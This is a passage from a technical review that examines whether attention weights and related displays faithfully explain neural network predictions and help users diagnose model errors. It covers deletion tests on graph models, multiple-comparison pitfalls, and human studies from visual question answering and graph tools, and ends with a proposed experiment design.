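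### Edits that create unfamiliar inputs

A network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of molecules. Chemistry limits how many bonds each atom can form, so deleting atoms or bonds can produce an impossible molecule that the model never saw in training. If the prediction then changes, the deleted atom may have mattered, or the model may just be responding to the unfamiliar input.

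*GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) demonstrated the problem with artificial graphs that contain either house-shaped or grid-shaped groups of nodes. The model had to tell which kind a graph contained, so edges outside those groups carried no information about the answer. Removing these edges before any others should not have lowered the model's accuracy, but it did. After further training on graphs with the same edges removed, the model's accuracy stayed constant, so the earlier fall had occurred because the graphs were unfamiliar.

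Further training is only a partial remedy. Each round took between 24 and 291 seconds on the datasets tested, too long for a dashboard that should respond to a click. Training also produces a different model. If two edges carry the same information and the original model uses only one, the retrained model can learn to use the other after the first is removed. The test can then show that a model can perform well without the removed edge, but not whether the original model relied on it.

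Another option is to keep the edge and set its weight to zero, which preserves the shape of the graph. But in the GAT that Amara and colleagues tested, this weight is added to the attention that the model computes from the nodes, so information can still cross the edge when the weight is zero. After further training, accuracy typically fell by only about a tenth as much as it did after deleting the edges. The masking test for GATT has a similar limitation.

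The 2022 paper on molecules proposes a generative model that plausibly fills in the missing part of the graph. This makes the input more realistic, but the filled-in part can affect the prediction. For text, Strobelt and colleagues let users replace a word with one that has a similar vector, which usually changes the sentence less than deleting the word.

Rescaling attention weights is another remedy of this kind. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because the output would otherwise shrink toward zero in a way that never occurred in training. Rescaling makes a deletion hard to interpret, but it also keeps the model's calculation closer to normal. This is another reason to run the deletion both with and without rescaling, and to be careful when the results disagree.

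How much this matters depends on the data. A paper with three citation links is as ordinary as one with four, so the edit to paper 1536 was probably harmless in this respect. A patient record that lists heart medication but no heart disease is more of a problem.

### What a sound check requires

Users should write down what they expect before they make an edit. For paper 1536, a user could have written that deleting any misclassified neighbour would raise the probability of "Theory" and deleting the correctly classified one would lower it. Otherwise, a user can keep editing until something happens. If each irrelevant edit had a 10% chance of flipping the model's prediction, independently of the others, a user who tried seven would have a 52% chance of seeing at least one flip.

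People find patterns that aren't there when they explore data in this way. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, gave people artificial datasets in which the true patterns were known, and over 60% of the insights participants reported were false. A statistical check that counted every comparison, including those that led nowhere, worked about as well as testing the insights on separate data. A dashboard should therefore record every edit, including those that changed nothing. Better charts alone may not be enough. In *Odds and insights* (2024), some displays of uncertainty reduced false discoveries, but participants still did worse than a standard statistical correction.

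The user also needs to edit elements with low attention for comparison. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) describes a test in which researchers removed a game-playing program's attention from every part of the screen with less than a tenth of the highest weight, then rescaled the rest. The program played just as well in four games, including Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. This is good evidence that it did not need the low-attention areas, but it does not show which of the remaining areas it needed.

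Comparison edits can also show that an apparent success is misleading. On most of their datasets, Amara and colleagues found that removing random edges reduced accuracy about as much as removing the edges known to be correct explanations. Several popular explanation methods did worse than random choice. Someone who had removed only the highest-scoring edges would have seen accuracy fall and concluded that the scores were right. By contrast, in the language models that Mudarisov and colleagues tested, keeping the most attended tokens preserved predictions much better than keeping random ones.

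Finally, the check has to cover many cases, chosen before anyone knows the results. In roughly 8% to 12% of documents in Serrano and Smith's tests of models that attend to whole sentences, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not. Someone looking for a convincing demonstration could therefore find one in about every ten documents.

For a GAT, a user could take 50 misclassified papers at random and, for each, separately delete the edge with the most attention and a random other edge. If attention were unrelated to influence, deleting the most attended edge would have the larger effect in about 25 of the 50 papers, and in 35 or more only about 0.3% of the time. The user should record the change in probability as well as any change in predicted class, since a tiny change in probability can flip the class of a paper near the border between two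 classes.

Software could run all of these deletions automatically, which would probably suit users better than more controls. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied 64 non-experts using what-if explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. Some participants could choose which features to change and how much each one counted, while others had fixed or randomly varied settings. Those with control reported the most mental demand and frustration but understood the model no better than the others.

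## Whether attention displays help users understand model errors

The case for attention displays is mostly that they are useful, so experiments with people should be able to settle much of it. If a display helps someone understand a model's errors, they should get better at predicting when the model will be wrong, or at finding out why it was.

Most direct tests use visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Participants see the picture, the question and sometimes an attention map, but not the model's answer, and guess whether that answer will be right.

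### Guessing when a model will be wrong

In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) ran this test on a transformer with four layers of twelve heads. The model divided each picture into a 7 × 7 grid, and the attention map showed how much attention each square received, averaged over the heads in the last layer. Paid workers made the guesses, with a bonus for accuracy, and five people judged each picture-question pair.

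People who saw the attention map guessed correctly 56.87% of the time, compared with 57.18% for people who saw no map, so the map did not help.

To find out why, Ray and colleagues measured each map's relevance, which is the rank correlation between the map and a record of where people looked when they answered the same question. Participants expected a right answer more often when relevance was high. But relevance was a poor guide to the model's errors, because it averaged 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a picture showed. Its attention was on the truck, but it answered "pickup" when the truck was a dump truck.

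The map shows only where the model attended, so it could not reveal that the model had misinterpreted the truck.

Choosing a better head helps only a little. Ray and colleagues used a separate set of pictures to search all 48 heads for the one whose relevance best separated right answers from wrong ones. Its relevance averaged 0.35 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (test statistic 3.87), but partly because the test set had 3,120 picture-question pairs. If right and wrong answers were about equally common and relevance followed a bell curve, someone using only exact relevance values would correctly classify about 53% of answers as right or wrong.

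### What error maps added

Ray and colleagues then added an error map. They trained another network to predict whether the model would fail, and used gradients to highlight the parts of the image that contributed to a prediction of failure. If the error map also highlights the truck, the user has a reason to doubt the answer.

Two groups saw error maps, one alongside attention from the best head and the other alongside a map that the second network had learned to produce by imitating where people look.

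| What people saw | All guesses correct | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Best head and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Imitation map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

People shown the best head and the error map caught 11 percentage points more of the model's failures than people without maps, but they did 4.5 points worse on its right answers. Part of this change is pessimism, since anyone who answers "wrong" more often will catch more failures. But they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a map, people expected a right answer in 64% of the cases where the model was right and 51% of the cases where it was wrong, a gap of 13 points. With the best head and the error map, the gap was 20 points.

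The imitation map and error map also produced a 20-point gap, without lowering accuracy on right answers. Both maps come from the second network and do not show the model's attention weights.

It is hard to say how much the error maps alone contributed. Nobody saw an error map by itself or with the ordinary attention map, so the best-head group differed from the ordinary group in two ways. Ray and colleagues also reported no significance test for people's accuracy. If all the judgments were independent, the overall gain of 2.8 points over no map would be about twice its standard error, and the gain on failures nearly six times. But five people judged each pair, so the real uncertainty is larger. In a test that accounted for this, the gain on failures would probably still be significant, but the overall gain might not be.

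Simply warning people that the model would probably fail might have helped them more than showing them error maps. The second network was about 70% accurate at predicting failure, while people who saw its error maps were right about 60% of the time.

### The headline gain of 30%

The paper's summary reports that the new explanations improve people's understanding of when the model is right "by an expected 30%", but the table shows smaller gains. Compared with ordinary attention maps, the new explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, or 6% of its starting value, and accuracy on failures alone by 11 points, or 22%.

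Ray and colleagues do not show how they calculated the 30%. It may come from charts that group cases by a helpfulness score, which measures how well relevance separates right answers from wrong ones within each group. People were more accurate in groups with high scores. If the 30% compares high-scoring groups with low-scoring ones, it is what people could gain if every map were as informative as the best ones. The 3-point gain is the better estimate of what a user would get, because a user with a single map cannot tell which group it belongs to without knowing which answers were right.

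In the charts, helpfulness scores and human accuracy also correlate above 0.9, but these correlations are between group averages, which leave out most of the variation between individual cases.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the helpfulness score does not measure faithfulness. They describe a map that highlights the middle of the image when the second network predicts a correct answer and random areas when it predicts a wrong one. This map scores 14.51, far above any real map, though it shows nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar hypothetical case, in which meaningless highlighting improves people's decisions.

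### Practice helped more than maps

Three years earlier, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues had reached a similar result with 280 online workers in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018). Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", paired with 100 pictures, the first 50 for training and the rest for testing. Some workers guessed whether the model would be right, and others guessed its exact answer.

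Some workers also learned after each training picture what the model had done. This raised their accuracy in predicting failures from 62.66% to about 76%, and in predicting exact answers from 21.27% to 51.11%. The workers were learning the model's habits. It usually answered "no" to the question about rain, and it counted people badly, relying on the general layout of the scene.

Attention maps made no significant difference in either task, whether they were shown with feedback, without feedback, or only during training. Bar charts of the model's confidence and gradient-based maps did not help either. A study of this size could miss a small effect, but any effect of the attention maps was probably much smaller than that of 50 examples with feedback.

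Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves before the study and found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations. They knew the model well, so the problem is not limited to beginners.

### A study in which explanations did help

An earlier paper, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), reported results more favourable to attention maps than Ray and colleagues suggest. They cite it as further evidence that the maps are not very helpful. The study divided 90 people into six groups of 15. A control group saw only pictures and questions. The other groups saw attention maps, maps of attended objects, descriptions and diagrams of the scene, all of these together, or an attention map that they could redraw. After each guess, everyone learned the right answer and the model's top answers.

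Every group with explanations was more accurate than the control group, but the difference was statistically significant only when the model was wrong. The explanation groups had this advantage even though the control group had more practice, averaging 275 trials per person compared with 56 for those who saw every kind of explanation.

The evidence for attention maps in particular is weaker. Alipour and colleagues report one p-value for all the groups together, and they seem to have calculated it as if the 10,513 trials were independent, although the trials came from only 90 people. The scene descriptions and diagrams also used labels that people had written for the pictures. A participant could tell from these labels that a scene was complicated and expect an error for that reason, without learning anything about the model.

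Participants also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their guess. Higher ratings went with more accurate guesses when the model was right, but with less accurate guesses when it was wrong. This should worry dashboard designers, because the explanations that people liked best misled them when they needed a warning. The result fits Ray and colleagues' finding about relevance, since people probably like a map that highlights the right object and then expect a correct answer.

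Participants who could redraw the attention map and see the model's new answer were more confident in their guesses than the other groups with explanations, but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might work better than one. They also point out that redrawing changes only how the model uses the picture, not how it uses the question, so the model could still answer wrongly after a participant redirected its attention correctly.

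### Text, records and recent models

Researchers studying attention over text and medical records have mostly not examined whether it helps users understand model errors. Carvallo and colleagues recorded how helpful medical experts found the weights, Pruthi and colleagues asked students about gender bias, and the builders of RetainVis collected experts' comments. None of them reported whether attention helped people catch wrong predictions.

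Some recent work compares attention maps for right and wrong answers, without testing people. If the maps look the same, even a skilled user cannot tell from them which answers are right.

Baggett, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to identify a crystal's symmetry from the peaks in its X-ray pattern in *Attention Is Not All You Need for Diffraction*. Missing peaks are important clues, so it matters whether the model attends to the gaps. The researchers drew attention maps for three correct predictions and three errors. Somewhat more attention fell between the peaks in the errors, but they call the contrast "modest rather than decisive", and six maps are too few to establish a general difference. They treat the maps as a diagnostic aid, not as proof of how the model reasons.

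The difference is larger in *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice visual puzzles. When models chose correctly, they gave the correct option 1.15 standard deviations more attention than the wrong ones, but when they chose wrongly, they gave about equal attention to the option they picked and the correct one. Attention maps for these puzzles therefore contain some information about errors, unlike the ordinary maps in the study by Ray and colleagues.

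Users would still struggle to act on what an attention display shows. Even in the quarter of cases where the correct option received the most attention, the models answered only 35.7% of the puzzles correctly, so a user who expected a correct answer in those cases would be wrong almost two times out of three.

Other researchers use maps to explain known errors. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) presents maps for six misclassified photographs. In one, the correct label was "hatchet", but the model answered with a breed of dog, and the map for that answer highlights a dog in the picture. This is a reasonable account of the error, but the method draws a separate map for each possible answer, and its map for "hatchet" highlights the hatchet. The maps show which part of the picture supports each answer, but they do not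 explain why the model chose the dog breed over "hatchet".

### What people have tested on graphs

Researchers have tested explanations of graph models much less often. Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues (2024), in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations*, counted only two papers on making such explanations understandable to people, one about finding new uses for drugs and the other about recommendations.

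Two other studies are closer to the question of errors, though neither used attention weights. In *GraphXAIN*, Cedro and Martens (2024) used a language model to turn GNNExplainer's output into a short story about each prediction. In one story, a basketball player probably earns a high salary partly because he has played many games, which suggests that he is reliable. Twenty machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated the original graphs, the stories and the two together on eight scales from 1 to 5. The stories scored 4.3 for being understandable, compared with 3.3 for the graphs.

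None of the eight scales measures whether people could spot a wrong prediction. On one, participants rate whether the explanation increased their trust in the prediction, so an explanation that increases trust in a wrong prediction would score well. The stories may increase trust in this way, because the language model can give a sensible reason that the graph model never used.

*Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing whether people prefer faithful explanations. Ten people looked at predictions about papers in the Cora citation network. Each explanation was a small part of the network, and participants could compare the model's prediction for that part with its prediction for the whole. They accepted explanations more readily when the small part reproduced the original prediction, and most readily when removing a piece of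 that part also changed the prediction a lot.

This suggests that people can recognize a more faithful explanation if the display includes the numbers they need to check it. Attention displays rarely include such numbers. But Liu and colleagues measured whether people accepted an explanation, and a person can correctly accept an explanation of a wrong prediction without noticing that the prediction is wrong.

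None of these graph studies tested whether an attention display helps people notice or explain errors. The evidence that it does consists of case studies and, for AttnAnalyzer, comments from two experts.

### Starting from groups of errors

Another way to diagnose a model is to start with its errors and look for what they have in common. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dashboard for doing this. The dashboard works with GATs, but none of its views displays attention weights.

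GNNLens compares the full graph model with two simpler ones, one that uses only the connections between nodes and one that uses only each node's own features. If the features-only model makes the same mistake as the full model, the features are a likely cause. GNNLens also shows whether a node's neighbours belong to the same class and how far away the nearest training examples are. Users can select all the errors that share certain properties and then look at individual nodes.

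In one case study, an expert examined a graph convolutional network that sorted 7,650 products into eight classes and misclassified 677. The error rate was highest in class 7, and the expert first guessed that this class had too few training examples. That guess was probably wrong, because class 0 also had few and the model classified most of its products correctly. The classes of the nearest training examples explained the errors better. For 355 of the 369 products in class 0, most of the nearest training examples belonged to the correct class, while for 264 of the 331 products in class 7, most did not.

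An attention map of one product could not have ruled out the first guess, because that took a comparison between two whole classes.

The other case study used a GAT on a citation network. The expert selected errors where the nearest training papers had the correct label but the papers with the most similar words did not. One error was on a neural networks paper that contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain", which are common in papers on probabilistic methods. The features-only model made the same errors on this group, so the words probably caused the GAT's errors too. A user could not have found this cause by looking only at the attention on neighbouring papers.

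The evidence that GNNLens helps users is not much stronger than the evidence for attention displays. Two co-authors carried out the case studies and did not test whether changing the suspected causes removed the errors. Jin and colleagues then had twelve outside experts follow a demonstrated procedure and rate the tool, without a control group. The experts gave it 4.25 out of 5 for identifying patterns of errors and 3.92 for analysing their causes.

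The crystal study offers better evidence for grouping errors, because it tested an explanation for them. Baggett and colleagues placed the model's 294 errors on a diagram of how the symmetry groups are related. In 191 of them, the model had chosen a related group with lower symmetry, and in only 27 a related group with higher symmetry. They suspected that the training data lacked an effect common in real samples, where the crystal grains line up and some peaks weaken or disappear. After they added this effect to the training data, accuracy rose from 9.54% to 13.54% and the errors toward lower symmetry fell to 157, though the correct answer appeared slightly less often among the model's top five. Grouping the errors therefore led to a specific change that could be tested, unlike the six attention maps.

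### Would experts do better with more time?

Someone who builds attention dashboards could object that the picture studies test the wrong people on the wrong task. A paid worker judges one unfamiliar picture after another, whereas an engineer may spend hours with one model, compare many cases and already know which predictions failed. The engineer wants to know why they failed, and an attention map that can't be used to predict an error might still help explain it.

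The objection about the task is a good one. In traffic forecasting, the true speed is known within the hour, so users can tell that a forecast was wrong without a map. The study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues also asked each worker only one question, which gave workers little chance to explore.

Users may also learn about a model's general strengths. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank what a model was good at and found that some explanations improved their rankings. Such rankings are closer to what an engineer needs when deciding which part of a model to fix than a judgment about whether one answer is right.

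There is little evidence on how expertise affects users' ability to predict a model's errors. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), an earlier paper by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, mentions that a researcher in visual question answering predicted the model's failures with 80% accuracy, while a researcher in another area of computer vision managed 60%. This comparison of two people is only anecdotal, but it suggests that the advantage comes from familiarity with such models, which an engineer can gain without an attention map.

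People experienced with data also misread displays. In the studies by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists trusted charts they had misunderstood, and interactive controls did not solve the problem. Longer use could correct such mistakes or give people more time to find patterns that aren't there. Existing studies don't show which happens, because none compares experts who spend hours using an attention display to experts who spend the same hours working without one.

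### An experiment that could decide it

In *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) asked 20 employees of a technology company to find errors made by models that analysed video of a building site. Ten could search the video only with written queries, while the other ten could also use a timeline and a scatterplot of the models' predictions. Participants had 20 minutes for each of two tasks.

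The researchers sorted the errors into 11 patterns, such as poor light or motion blur. In the first task, people with the visual tools found an average of 20.27 images per pattern, compared with 6.36 for the others. In the second, the averages were 32.45 and 14.45. People with the visual tools also reported less mental effort.

This design has a control group and measures what people found instead of what they thought of the tool, but it would need several changes to settle the dispute about attention. Neighbouring frames of a video look alike, so one error can account for many of the images found. Participants guessed at the causes of errors, and nobody checked their guesses. Song and colleagues also reported no significance test for the number of images found.

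A test of attention displays could use a traffic model and engineers who work with such models. The experimenters would train several copies of the model, each with a known fault, such as swapped records from two sensors, a link missing from the road network, or a sensor clock set half an hour late. Builders of attention dashboards could choose some of the faults in advance, so they could not later call the test unfair.

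Every engineer would get the same speeds, forecasts, errors and street map, and would work for several sessions of a few hours. The groups would differ in only one panel:

| Group | Extra panel | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary charts | None | How much engineers find without attention |
| Raw attention | The model's own weights | Whether the weights add anything |
| Decoy attention | Weights from unrelated forecasts by the same model | Whether any convincing picture would do as well |
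| Recalculated attention | Weights combined across layers | Whether recalculation helps people, not just accuracy on technical tests |

The main result would be the number of faults that each engineer found and explained correctly. The experimenters would also count wrong explanations, since a display that prompts many guesses will lead to some correct ones by luck. Each engineer would then predict which forecasts in a new set would be badly wrong. The experimenters should report the accuracy of these predictions separately for good and bad forecasts, because error maps raised accuracy for one and lowered it for the other in one of the groups tested by Ray and colleagues. Finally, the experimenters would make the repair that each engineer recommended and measure whether the model improved on new data.

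Ten people per group would be too few. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each needs roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{difference}}\right)^2$$

people. Suppose there are eight faults, the standard deviation is 1.5 faults, and attention helps an engineer find one more. Each group then needs 36 people, or 144 in all. With ten per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about two faults. Finding 144 specialists would be expensive, but Kaur and colleagues recruited 119 practitioners for a shorter study, so it is not out of the question. Dropping the group with recalculated weights would reduce the number to 108.

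If engineers shown raw attention found more faults than those shown ordinary charts or decoys, without making more wrong diagnoses, the builders' claim would have the support it now lacks. If the decoys helped just as much, the benefit would come from having another picture to think about, not from the attention weights. If recalculated attention helped but raw attention did not, developers would have a practical reason to change what their dashboards show.
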